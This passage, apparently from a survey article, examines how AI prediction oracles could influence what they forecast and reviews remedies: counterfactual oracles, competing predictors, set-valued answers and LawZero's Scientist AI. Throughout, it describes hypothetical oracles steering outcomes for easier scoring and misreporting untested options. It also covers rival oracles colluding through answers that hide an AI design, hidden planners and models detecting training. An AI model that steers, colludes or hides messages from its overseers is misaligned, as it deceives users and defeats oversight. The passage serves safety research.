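This oracle still has an incentive to influence events, because investors may buy shares in whichever company it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. They warn against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. For example, a trusted "yes" to "Will this bank fail?" could start a run. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers protects well against elaborate persuasion, but it does little to stop the oracle from making the world easier to predict.

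This approach allows questions that are hard to grade in other ways. For example, a funder choosing between research projects could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

Users might want to combine several such oracles. Suppose any five-bit message is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. Two oracles could each supply half. This is safe if users can check the first half before running the second oracle. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could also build up a dangerous message one answer at a time.

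### Asking again

The counterfactual oracle's reward works as intended only if hiding an answer leaves people without a forecast. The health service would still have one if it saw a blank screen and asked a second oracle, so Armstrong and O'Rourke say that users must not do this.

Suppose they do it anyway, and the second oracle has the same design and its own 1% chance of hiding its answer. When the first answer is hidden, people read the second one 99% of the time and take precautions. If both oracles forecast *p*, the chance of an outbreak in the first oracle's scored cases is

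0.99 × (0.8 − 0.6*p*) + 0.01 × 0.8

Setting this equal to *p* gives a forecast of about 50.2%, so the two oracles are almost back at the 50% fixed point that the design was supposed to avoid.

Rubi and Johannes expect that users would ask again, perhaps in different words, because they want the answer. The same problem can arise even if nobody breaks the rule. They imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle's forecast is based on the assumption that nobody will read it but that people will read the other oracle's forecast. The two forecasts are consistent only at a fixed point.

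This is less worrying than an ordinary oracle that picks the most predictable fixed point. Neither oracle can affect the outcomes its developers score it on, so neither gains by making them more predictable. The pair could still determine whether a bank survives, but ease of forecasting wouldn't be the reason for the outcome. The danger is greater if the same oracle answers both times, since a habit of giving high or low forecasts would then affect its own scored outcomes. Developers who kept the version with the best record could end up selecting for habits that make events easier to predict.

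One remedy is to use a single random draw to decide whether to hide all the oracles' answers to a question. In the outbreak example, both oracles would then go back to forecasting 80%. A company could easily arrange this for its own systems. But rival companies would have to agree on it, and all their customers would have to go without an answer at the same time.

Rubi and Johannes also consider asking what would happen if the oracle didn't exist. But people in that world would want an oracle and might build one, which brings the problem back. A world where nobody could build any oracle would avoid this, but it might be too different from ours for its forecasts to be useful. Developers also couldn't train on it, because it never occurs. As a compromise, they imagine replacing the real oracle with a much simpler one whose answers are fixed. People in that world would still get a forecast,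 but it wouldn't depend on the real oracle's answer.

### Oracles that cooperate

Two counterfactual oracles might also help each other on purpose. Each can earn a reward only when its own answer is hidden, but in 99% of those cases people read the other oracle's answer. Suppose each oracle uses the least important digits of a long answer to secretly encode the design of an AI that would make the other oracle's forecast come true. Each would give this help when it has no reward at stake and receive it when it does.

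A causal oracle, which considers only what its own answer causes, has no reason to start such an exchange. An acausal oracle might, because it treats its choice as evidence of what similar oracles will choose. But making one's own oracle causal isn't a complete defence. If the other oracle has already committed to smuggling out an AI, that AI could arrange events so that the causal oracle scores well only by giving a harmful answer too.

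A shared random draw would stop this as well, because people would never read either answer in a scored case. Another proposal is to have each oracle reason as if every similar oracle would give a blank answer. This would leave it with nobody to trade with, but developers would need a way to build that assumption into a trained system and check that it remained. The trade also requires answers long enough to contain a working design, so it isn't a concern for an oracle that answers only in whole percentages.

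### Counterfactual worlds that are easy to predict

Nobody can check what would have happened in a counterfactual world, so Rubi and Johannes worry that training may push an oracle towards a world that is easier to predict than the right one. For example, an oracle asked for next week's share price in a world where nobody reads its answer might base its prediction on a world where a disaster has closed the stock exchange. The disaster would explain why nobody read the answer and make the price very easy to predict.

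In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, a forecast based on an imaginary disaster would score badly, because the unread case really occurs and a random device causes it. The worry applies more to Holtman's blank screen and to worlds without oracles, where no real outcome would correct the mistake. But no real outcome would reward it either, so the oracle would favour the easy world only if it already ranked its answers by the score it expected.

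The hidden cases can also cause problems. Suppose some researchers commit to working on a problem for a year whenever the oracle's answer is hidden, and ask it what report they will write. This is attractive because 99% of the time they would get a year's work immediately. But if the oracle predicts that a hostile AI is likely to control their institute by the end of the year, its most accurate answer may be whatever that AI would write, and the researchers would probably read it. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists this among several problems the design leaves unsolved, and criticises Armstrong and O'Rourke for calling their oracles safe.

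### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig objects that anyone who reads a counterfactual forecast already knows its premise is false. In the startup example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle gives no answer. If the oracle announces 40%, investors react and the chance falls to about 31%, so the number the founder received is no longer her actual chance of success. Heitzig adds that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, so a forecast that assumes no influence isn't what they asked for.

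How much this matters depends on what the reader has to decide. A health service considering a vaccination campaign can learn from a forecast of 80% what to expect if it does nothing, but it also needs to know how well vaccination would work. The oracle can learn this only if the service vaccinates in some of the cases where the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medical treatments, where an answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when nobody has read the forecast. Splitting the 100 hidden cases evenly between vaccination and doing nothing would leave about 50 outcomes for each.

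The founder can't run such an experiment, because she wants to know how investors will respond to the forecast itself. She could at least learn from Armstrong's special symbol that the forecast will make a difference. But an honest forecast made without the symbol would have to be self-fulfilling, and in her case 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true, so somebody or something still has to choose among them.

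## Rules for choosing among self-fulfilling answers

The founder's oracle could accurately announce a 10%, 80% or 90% chance that her startup will succeed. Hiding the answer avoids the choice, but she wants to read it. Some researchers therefore accept that answers will affect events, and try to stop the oracle from choosing among them to improve its score. They propose training it in a way that ignores its influence, scoring it against a rival, or having it report a range set by a fixed rule.

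### Holding the outcome fixed

A predictor can lower its expected Brier penalty by making its forecast *p* more accurate or by changing the real probability, *f*(*p*). The slope of the penalty with respect to the forecast separates the two:

2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*)

The left-hand term pushes the forecast towards the truth, and the right-hand term pushes it towards whatever makes the outcome easier to predict. The left-hand term is zero when the forecast is honest, so any remaining incentive to change the forecast comes from the right-hand term.

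Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that use only the left-hand term. One uses a stop-gradient, a software instruction to treat the outcome's probability as a constant when calculating how to adjust the forecast. Another is repeated risk minimisation, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied in 2020. In this method, developers look at the outcomes that followed the last forecast, find the forecast that would have scored best on them, and publish that one next. With a strictly proper scoring rule and plenty of data, the forecast that follows *p* is *f*(*p*).

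For the bank, this gives:

| Rounds of retraining | First forecast 50% | First forecast 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 65% |
| 4 | 37% | 70% |
| 8 | 17% | 79% |
| 12 | 10% | 86% |
| 20 | 10% | 90% |

The bank and its depositors are the same in both columns, and only the first forecast differs.

The forecasts don't always settle. Suppose that near 50%, each extra point in the forecast lowers the real chance by two points. Announcing 52% makes the real chance 46%, announcing 46% makes it 58%, and the swings keep growing. Smaller steps fix this, since moving a third of the way from 52% towards 46% lands on 50%. But they don't help when no accurate forecast exists. Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it, so training would push the forecast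 back and forth across 70% indefinitely.

Developers can also define the goal in terms of regret. Oesterheld and colleagues measure regret by comparing the oracle's score with that of a forecaster who knows the real probabilities, scoring both on the outcomes that followed the oracle's forecasts. Under mild conditions, the oracle's average regret falls to zero if and only if its average prediction error does. If developers instead compared the oracle's score with what it could have scored by making a different forecast and causing different outcomes, they would again reward influence.

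They could also bring the incentive back by accident. Suppose they recorded the average score for each possible announcement and had the oracle give the one with the best average. The newspaper's AI would then learn to announce that a run was certain.

### Is an arbitrary choice safer than an optimised one?

Oesterheld and colleagues think an oracle trained this way could be safer, because it reports its real beliefs and doesn't select a fixed point to serve any goal. In the bank example, if the first forecast were equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the chance of a run would end up at 10% three times in five and at 90% otherwise, averaging 42%. An AI that optimised its Brier score would make the chance of a run 94.6% every time.

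When the safe outcome is more predictable, though, the optimiser would do better than the lottery. The advantage of an arbitrary choice appears over many questions, because its effects don't all push the world in one direction. But this assumes the starting points are unrelated. A model that had just learned from a year of bank failures, for example, might start above 60% for every bank in the country.

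Armstrong's more basic worry is that a self-confirming forecast can have almost nothing to do with what people wanted to know. For example, a donor who could give up to £2 million has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and asks it to predict the gift. The donor then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, so an accurate charity gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to the limit, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The original cheque doesn't affect either result, and adjusting by a penny instead of a pound wouldn't either.

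Probabilities behave similarly when people follow a forecast closely. With *f*(*p*) = 0.95*p* + 0.03, the only accurate announcement is 60%. Raising the constant by one point, to 0.04, changes that to 80%, and lowering the constant to 0.01 changes it to 20%. With a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.95, a one-point change in the constant would move the accurate announcement by only 1.25 points.

Armstrong accepts that such perverse donors hardly exist, and that real self-fulfilling forecasts mostly concern events that could easily have gone either way. The greater danger is a forecast that completely changes people's plans. The owner of a modestly profitable company might close it if a trusted AI predicted no profit next year. If the AI predicted a hundred times the usual profit, the owner might cancel everything else to bet on the one project that could earn that much. In Armstrong's most exotic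 example, the digits of a profit forecast spell out advice to build a superintelligence, which then delivers exactly that profit.

A simple predictor is unlikely to find an answer like that, but Armstrong fears that one that learns from people's reactions could gradually find one. Blocking the gradient removes the reward for looking for such answers but doesn't exclude them, because they are stable too. So this kind of training is most convincing where forecasts have modest influence, because there is then only one fixed point, usually not far from what would have happened anyway.

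### Asking about each option separately

Many forecasts affect events only because somebody uses them to decide what to do. In the intensive-care unit, a forecast of a patient's risk of death can change the care the patient gets, and so change the risk. The unit could avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. Once the doctors have chosen, the forecasts have no further effect on the patient.

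But the predictor can still influence the choice. If it accurately forecasts a 20% risk of death with the care and 90% without, the unit provides the care and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If it falsely forecasts a 95% risk with the care, the unit withholds it, and 70 more patients in every hundred die. The false forecast is then never tested. Only the accurate 90% forecast is scored, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

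Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. According to Hudson's summary, when there is one predictor and the asker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead the asker to the best option. A rule that treated outcomes differently would need somebody to specify which outcomes are good.

Markets have the same difficulty. In a decision market, traders forecast the result of every option, and the organisers cancel the bets on options that aren't chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company using such a market to choose between solar and wind power. The market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. It gives solar a 67% chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance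 is 33%.

If she says so, the company builds wind turbines and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar panels and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting that forecast. The company ends up with a 33% chance of profit instead of 40%. The trader wants to profit from an earlier mistake rather than make the world predictable, but the damage is similar.

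Chen and colleagues prove that forecasters have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if the asker takes each option with nonzero probability. The asker can then divide each score by the probability of the option taken, so that rare choices count for more. Each forecast then matters equally on average, and a forecaster gains nothing by making one option more likely than another.

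The drawback is that the asker must sometimes ignore good advice. If the intensive-care unit withheld the extra care from a random 1% of patients, about seven more patients in every thousand would die. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking terrible options at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. Very rare choices also produce very little training data.

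Chen and colleagues propose instead asking one expert for a recommendation and rewarding the expert according to how well it turns out. This method needs no randomness and works for many kinds of preferences. But the asker has to state how good each result would be, and a predictor rewarded for good results has a stake in what happens. People who propose oracles usually hope to avoid both problems.

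### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors. Each gives a forecast for every option, the asker chooses one, and each predictor's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose two predictors announce *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the chosen option, and the real probability is *q*. With the negative Brier score, the expected reward of the one that announced *p*₁ is

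(*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)²

Both predictors' scores also include the penalty *q*(1 − *q*) for the uncertainty of the outcome, but subtracting one score from the other removes it. A predictor that steers the asker towards an option that is easier to predict therefore helps its rival exactly as much as itself. It can improve its reward only by reducing its own error or by exploiting its rival's.

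The asker also needs a way to handle disagreement between the predictors. In Hudson's main version, the asker believes the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose both predictors report to an intensive-care unit that extra care would raise the risk of death to 95%. The unit withholds the care, and each predictor gets a reward of zero because their scores are equal. Either could do better by reporting the true risk of 20%. The unit would then provide the care, and the accurate predictor would gain 0.75², or about 0.56, while the other would lose the same amount.

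Exaggerating an option's benefits is also a mistake. If one predictor forecasts that a useless drug would cut the risk from 90% to 10%, the unit tries the drug, and a rival that forecast 90% gains 0.64. In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the real probabilities, in every equilibrium the asker takes the best option and all the forecasts for that option are honest.

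When two predictors disagree, an asker might reasonably refuse to believe the more optimistic forecast. Averaging the two forecasts also works if the asker's preferences meet a standard condition, which anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies. With three or more predictors, one honest predictor might be unable to outweigh the others, although several honest ones could.

Forecasts for options the asker doesn't choose may still be somewhat wrong, because they aren't scored. But a forecast can't be wildly wrong, because a rival could then profit by getting the asker to choose that option. To get strictly honest forecasts for several options, the asker can choose randomly among them. The asker can exclude any unacceptable option, which isn't possible in a decision market with full randomisation.

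Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that treats outcomes alike and achieves this kind of honesty must have the same zero-sum form. Developers are therefore unlikely to arrive at such a rule by accident.

### What the competition assumes

The proof requires every predictor to know the real probabilities. Otherwise, a better-informed predictor can gain by lying. Suppose two predictors know that drug X leaves a 20% risk of death. One also knows that drug Y leaves a 40% risk, but the other thinks Y's risk is 70%. If the better-informed predictor is honest, the hospital chooses X and both predictors get zero. If it claims that Y's risk is 19%, the hospital chooses Y. The better-informed predictor's squared error is then 0.044 and its rival's is 0.09, so it gains 0.046 while patients get the worse drug.

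Competition removes the reward for making outcomes predictable, but a predictor that knows more than its rival gains by steering the asker toward the choice the rival is most wrong about, as the solar trader did. Hudson names the assumption that both predictors have the same information as a priority for further work, and considers it less of a concern when both are part of the same model.

The list of options also has to be detailed enough to limit how much the forecast influences the asker's other choices. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a forecast that the meal will disappoint might lead the diner to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true. Longer lists reduce this influence, and Hudson shows that the asker can search them quickly by repeatedly splitting the list in half, so a thousand options would take about ten comparisons.

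No such list exists for the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, because thousands of depositors each decide for themselves. The design suits a hospital or company that makes one decision at a time, but it is much harder to apply to a public forecast.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight options and eight outcomes. To make steering easy to learn, Hudson included each forecast's effect on the simulated asker's choice in the training updates. With ordinary training, the predictor became very accurate about the option taken, but its accuracy across all options rose early and then fell sharply, and the asker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all options and the asker's results both kept improving.

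In one version, the predictor competed against an identical copy of itself, which was almost the same as using a stop-gradient. When Hudson applied the two methods to a model that had already learned to steer, they reduced the steering by similar amounts. Competition between two slightly different versions of the model reduced it further and faster. The two versions stayed honest even though they disagreed, which is mildly reassuring about the drug example. But they were variants of one model and had learned from the same data, so neither is likely to have had much information that the other lacked.

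### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig removes the oracle's choice by having it report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. The rule must do more than require the set to contain the real probability. An answer of "0% to 100%" always meets that requirement but is uninformative. In the startup example, "10%" and "90%" also meet it, so the oracle would still have to choose.

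Heitzig's stricter test accounts for the different beliefs readers might form from the answer. A founder who hears "10% to 40%" may decide to believe 10%, or 20% to 30%, and act on that. The set must contain the probability that would result from each such belief, and no others.

The oracle can build the smallest such set from the bottom up. The startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, and every acceptable set must include this baseline. If people believed 40%, the real chance would be about 31%, so the oracle adds that number too. It then considers every way of reading the numbers collected so far, adds the results to the set, and repeats. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, which covers operations whose output never shrinks when their input grows, guarantees that a smallest acceptable set exists, so nobody has to select one.

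In Heitzig's version of the example, an ambiguous answer unsettles the founder and moves her chances back towards 40%. The smallest set then contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because no interpretation of the numbers along the way leads to either.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, which puts all the self-fulfilling numbers into the set at the start. For the startup, this gives a range from 10% to 90%. If the founder hears that range, her real chance of success is about 41%, which falls within it, so the answer is correct. But the range is so wide that she may learn little from it beyond how much depends on what people believe.

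The designer still has to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. But the designer makes that choice once, before anyone asks a question, and others can inspect it, so the oracle doesn't choose separately for each founder.

### From the baseline to the equilibrium

The answer is much simpler if it has to be a single unbroken range. Heitzig proves that, under two conditions, the range runs from the baseline to the fixed point reached by starting at the baseline and repeatedly asking for an updated forecast. First, the event's probability must change continuously with the forecast and never fall when the forecast rises. Second, announcing a range must never cause a reaction outside those that the individual numbers in it would cause.

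The startup breaks the second condition because the founder dislikes ambiguity. If people instead reacted to a range as they would to its midpoint, the oracle could follow the numbers 40%, 31%, 23%, 17% and so on down to 10%, and would report "10% to 40%".

In the bank example, the rule uses the same sequences as repeated retraining but reports both ends of each. If the chance of a run is 50% when the newspaper prints nothing, the answer is "10% to 50%". If it is 65%, the answer is "65% to 90%". Readers can see how far the forecasts could move the outcome, which 10% or 90% alone would not show. The rule is still very sensitive near the dividing line. A baseline of 59% gives "10% to 59%" and a baseline of 61% gives "61% to 90%", so a small error in estimating the baseline could switch the answer from one range to the other. Heitzig accepts this jump because people's reactions lead in different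 directions on either side of the line.

The outbreak example doesn't meet the other condition, since higher forecasts make an outbreak less likely, but the same procedure still gives an answer. The chance is 80% if nobody expects an outbreak, and announcing 80% lowers it to 32%. If ranges don't cause more extreme reactions than single numbers, all later steps stay between those two figures, so the oracle reports "32% to 80%". This range is wider than the distance from the baseline to the fixed point at 50%. A health service would learn that its precautions matter a great deal, but it would get a poor estimate of the risk that remains after it reads the answer.

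When a forecast has no influence, the set shrinks to a single probability. A wide set is therefore at least partly a sign that the forecast influences the outcome. If an oracle gave very wide answers to most questions, its users would see how little information a single number could have given them.

For simple ranges, the calculation needs only one number at a time, and the oracle can stop once a new number falls inside the range it already has. The general version is far more demanding. A set of *n* numbers has 2*ⁿ* possible readings, so the collection could grow from 1 to 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536 numbers in four steps. Heitzig makes the problem finite by rounding outwards to a fixed grid, so the reported set is never narrower than the exact one. Even so, for an answer of three numbers at a precision of 0.1, the calculation is only guaranteed to finish within about 290 billion steps. A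 limit that high is of little practical use, though real calculations might finish much sooner.

### Learning how people would respond

All of these calculations need the response function, including its values for answers that the oracle never gives. Heitzig suggests training one network to predict what would happen after each hypothetical answer, and using a separate search to find the set. The scaffold in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI could run that search. Developers would score the network only on its accuracy, and wouldn't let the training updates pass through the search. Because the network predicts ordinary probabilities, they could use an ordinary scoring rule and wouldn't need a way to score a set.

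But developers can observe only the outcome that follows the answer the oracle gives, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate what would have followed other answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke's hidden answers would supply the baseline. To estimate the slope, which is how much an event's probability changes with the published forecast, developers could vary the forecasts slightly at random. If they raised half of the forecasts near 50% by five points and lowered the other half by five, they would need about 10,000 forecasts to measure the slope with a standard error of 0.1. That may not be precise enough. With a constant of 0.03, a slope of 0.95 puts the fixed point at 60%, while a slope of 0.85 puts it at 20%.

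Small variations in the oracle's answers also reveal nothing about how people would react to a very different answer. If the oracle usually rates a startup at 10%, somebody would have to publish a 90% forecast to find out how investors would react to it. Records of other people's forecasts could help, although investors may trust those forecasts less than the oracle's.

Where there are no data, the network's guesses can determine the reported range without being scored. The predictor in the intensive-care example gained influence the same way, by misreporting the result of an option that its own forecast ensured nobody would try. Fixing the rule in advance prevents the search from favouring an answer, but a network with a reason to favour one could still do so by skewing its estimates of how people would respond to the other answers.

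## Training a predictor that has no stake in outcomes

Heitzig's rule specifies how an oracle turns its estimates into an answer, but the network that produces the estimates could still skew them if it had an incentive to favour one outcome. The Scientist AI is an attempt to train a network without one. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and tries to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. The player could be right by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. An oracle whose answers people read can similarly affect the outcomes it predicts. LawZero's remedy is to keep the predictor's training from depending in any way on how the predicted events turn out.

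### From documents to released answers

The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* has three stages. In the first, software records as fact only direct measurements, the output of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements. It records everything else as a claim that somebody made, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated on a page in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The software records only that the Society made this claim, and the predictor estimates whether it is true.

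A language model trained to continue text learns to write like the people in its data, including the fraudsters. The Scientist AI's predictor has to explain why people wrote what they did, and it must always consider the explanation that the claim is true. Suppose a newspaper reports that a bank is insolvent. If 5% of similar banks are insolvent, and the newspaper reports insolvency for 60% of the insolvent ones and 3% of the sound ones, the chance that this bank is insolvent is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.0285), or 51%. That 51% is a Bayesian posterior, the result of updating the 5% starting probability, called the prior, on the evidence of the report.

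In the second stage, training moves the predictor *Q* towards the posterior for every question it might face:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *y* is the statement being evaluated, *x* is the context, *P*₀ is the prior and *D*ₙ is a fixed dataset of *n* records. The training loss *J*(*Q*) is zero only if *Q* matches the posterior *P*ₙ on every question. Calculating the exact posterior over so many statements is infeasible, so a second model, the Explainer, generates a few statements that might explain the answer. The predictor then estimates how likely each one is and averages over them.

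The scores in earlier sections, such as the Brier score, compare a forecast for next winter with what happens next winter. The loss *J* compares the forecast with a posterior that the prior and the old data have already determined, so its loss stays the same even if the forecast changes what happens that winter.

In the third stage, separate code called the scaffold controls what gets released. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The scaffold then requests the probability that releasing this number would lead to serious harm, receives 30%, and returns "noprediction" instead of the 55%.

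This check, the guardrail, compares the risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. It measures both in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. If withholding the answer in the toxin example carried a 1% risk, releasing it would raise the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.85, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 42.

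The comparison works best when saying nothing is safe. It isn't safe in the outbreak example, where withholding a warning leaves the risk at 80%. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training is consequence-invariant if nothing in it rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects of its answers in deployment. This condition covers the loss, the updates and the choice between checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and it applies whether the effects are real, predicted or desired.

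| Practice | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Predicting what a published forecast would cause | Yes |
| Rewarding a published forecast for coming true | No |
| Choosing between checkpoints by their error on the fixed dataset | Yes |
| Choosing between checkpoints by their error after deployment | No |
| Adding last year's outcomes to the dataset for a new training run | Yes |
| Withholding an answer because it would probably cause harm | Yes, if the scaffold does it |

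This is also the paper's answer to the worry that a system trained to minimise prediction error will learn to influence what it predicts. The predictor may well work out that a certain forecast would start a bank run, but that effect never leads training to make the forecast more likely.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule formally, using symmetry. For any swap of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, the training objective must give a predictor and its swapped version the same value. Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. Whatever chance of a step to the right the predictor announces becomes the actual chance, as long as it is between 25% and 75%.

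A predictor could steer the marker towards position 10 by announcing 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it is to the right. Swapping left and right gives a predictor that steers towards −10. An objective that favoured the first predictor over the second would fail the test, because they differ only in where they send the marker.

However, as the paper points out, the swap can't detect a predictor that steers towards zero, because that predictor is its own mirror image. Steering towards zero simplifies the world by making most steps easier to predict, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.19 instead of the 0.25 for announcing 50%. An objective that rewarded live accuracy would also pass this test, since a 75% chance of moving left is as predictable as a 75% chance of moving right. In this example, the protection therefore comes from the plain rule against using deployed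 outcomes, not from the symmetry. The paper leaves the exact relationship between the two versions to future work.

### Released answers as interventions

The predictor also has to forecast the effects of its own answers without mistaking correlation for causation. If oracles mostly give a 90% chance of a run for banks that are already in trouble, then a 90% forecast is evidence that the bank made bad loans, but publishing the forecast doesn't make those loans any worse.

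The design therefore treats each released answer as an intervention, written do(*Q̃* = *q*), where *Q̃* is the released answer. The predictor has to estimate what would happen if somebody set the answer to *q*, and it may change its estimates only for later events. In the bank example, its estimate of the chance of a run given do(*Q̃* = *q*) is an estimate of the response function *f*(*q*). An answer is consistent if

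*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃* = *q*))

which is the fixed-point condition again. No training signal may pass back through the released answer, as with the stop-gradient.

If several answers are consistent, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. It could prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that would be 10%. The oracle's operators would then be deciding openly that the bank should survive. Heitzig proposes set-valued answers, which would spare them this choice.

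If no answer is consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest, but this rule alone can produce odd results. The weak bridge has a 90% chance of collapse if it stays open and a 10% chance if the city closes it. The city closes it for any forecast of at least 50%. In whole percentages, the closest answer is 50%, which is wrong by 40 points and leads the city to close the bridge. If the chances were instead 88% and 5%, announcing 50% would be wrong by 45 points and announcing 49% by only 39, so the scaffold would announce 49% and the city would leave the bridge open. The city would lose its warning even though both chances of collapse had fallen. Choosing the answer with the least predicted harm would avoid this.

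### The safety bound

Even with nothing in training to reward it, chance could produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. Their main theorem limits the probability that training has produced one by step *t*:

*ν*ₜ(dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

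All the predictors that random initialisation could produce fall into bands of similar training loss. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. *C*_bad is the greatest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

Before training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most *R*_shell. Training multiplies that share by at most *C*_bad, so afterward it is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell in every band. The overall probability of a dangerous result is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that product either. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most 50, the probability of a dangerous result is at most 1 in 20,000.

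All the difficulty lies in the two numbers, neither of which can be computed in practice, according to the paper. Its argument that *R*_shell is small uses the example of a predictor that monitors a mental-health chatbot. Suppose harming 100 users takes 100 replies to each, and the predictor has to wrongly approve all 10,000. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make them all. The paper presents this as an illustration and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

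But mistakes in a neural network are often far from independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. In an extreme case, a predictor answers 50% to everything. It estimates the same risk of harm whether the scaffold releases a reply or withholds it, so the guardrail detects no increase in risk and approves all 10,000 replies. *R*_shell is the worst share in any band, including bands that contain predictors like this one, even though nobody would knowingly deploy them. The paper's appendix gives a version of the bound that weights each band by how likely training is to be in it, which helps once training has moved on to better predictors.

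It is reasonable to expect a small *C*_bad, because training has no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors and could favour them only through an accidental correlation with something it does respond to, such as fit to the data. But how small *C*_bad has to be depends on *R*_shell. If training doubled the frequency of each of 10,000 independent mistakes, it would multiply the dangerous share by about 10^3,010, which would still be negligible next to 10^20,000. If one common flaw made one predictor in a million dangerous, a *C*_bad of a million would make the bound useless.

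To test the claim, researchers could train many predictors, search for dangerous ones with similar losses, and reject a proposed value of *R*_shell if they found too many. Failing to find any would not prove that the value was right.

The argument also applies best to harms that require many coordinated mistakes. One published number may be enough to start a bank run, so the rarity of coordinated mistakes gives little protection against it. The theorem also covers only the harm that the designers specify. A predictor that made markets slightly calmer and people slightly more conventional would not count as dangerous unless the designers had listed those effects as harms.

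The paper is candid about what it doesn't establish. Besides deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, it leaves open:

- whether the data contain enough information for even a perfect posterior to recognise the hazards;
- whether many answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to a serious harm;
- whether the guarantee survives when several such predictors interact, as the rival counterfactual oracles did;
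- how to sort the sources, since the paper gives requirements for this step but no finished algorithm.

Readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small have a fallback argument. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system becomes safe if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. This argument doesn't cover real predictors, which will all fall short of that limit.

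A more modest case for the design doesn't depend on either number. In a forum discussion of LawZero's 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic wrote that the approach didn't seem to provide any assurance of safety. Someone replied that the more developers train on outcomes, and the longer the time horizon, the more likely they are to create a dangerous agent. If that is right, consequence-invariant training reduces the risk, even if nobody can say by how much.

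### A planner inside the predictor

A network trained only to predict might still develop an internal process that pursues goals. In the comments on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one reader objects that the argument is about an agent trapped in a box and told to forecast, whereas people build predictors by fitting models to past observations. The reply is that the best-fitting model may itself pursue goals, because goal-seeking is a more general method than a collection of rules of thumb.

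Bengio and colleagues respond that a predictor with zero loss is identical to the posterior, so it cannot have a second aim. Before training reaches zero loss, a predictor with a hidden plan would have to make mistakes that served the plan, and the loss penalises mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also require training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm.

This deters a planner less if it needs only a few mistakes. If the loss were an average squared error, giving a completely wrong answer to one question in a million would add only 0.000001 to it. Consequence-invariance doesn't remove such a planner either, because a planner waiting to use its influence can fit the old records as well as a predictor that ignores its own influence.

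A planner would also benefit from knowing when it was being trained. In an experiment listed on LawZero's research page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the activations of language models while the models processed a particular sentence. They either switched some activations off, as a training technique called dropout does, or added random noise, then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, they could also learn to distinguish dropout from noise. Since developers use dropout mainly in training, a model might be able to use it as a sign that training is under way, though the experiment doesn't show that any model does so.

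### Retraining as a slow feedback loop

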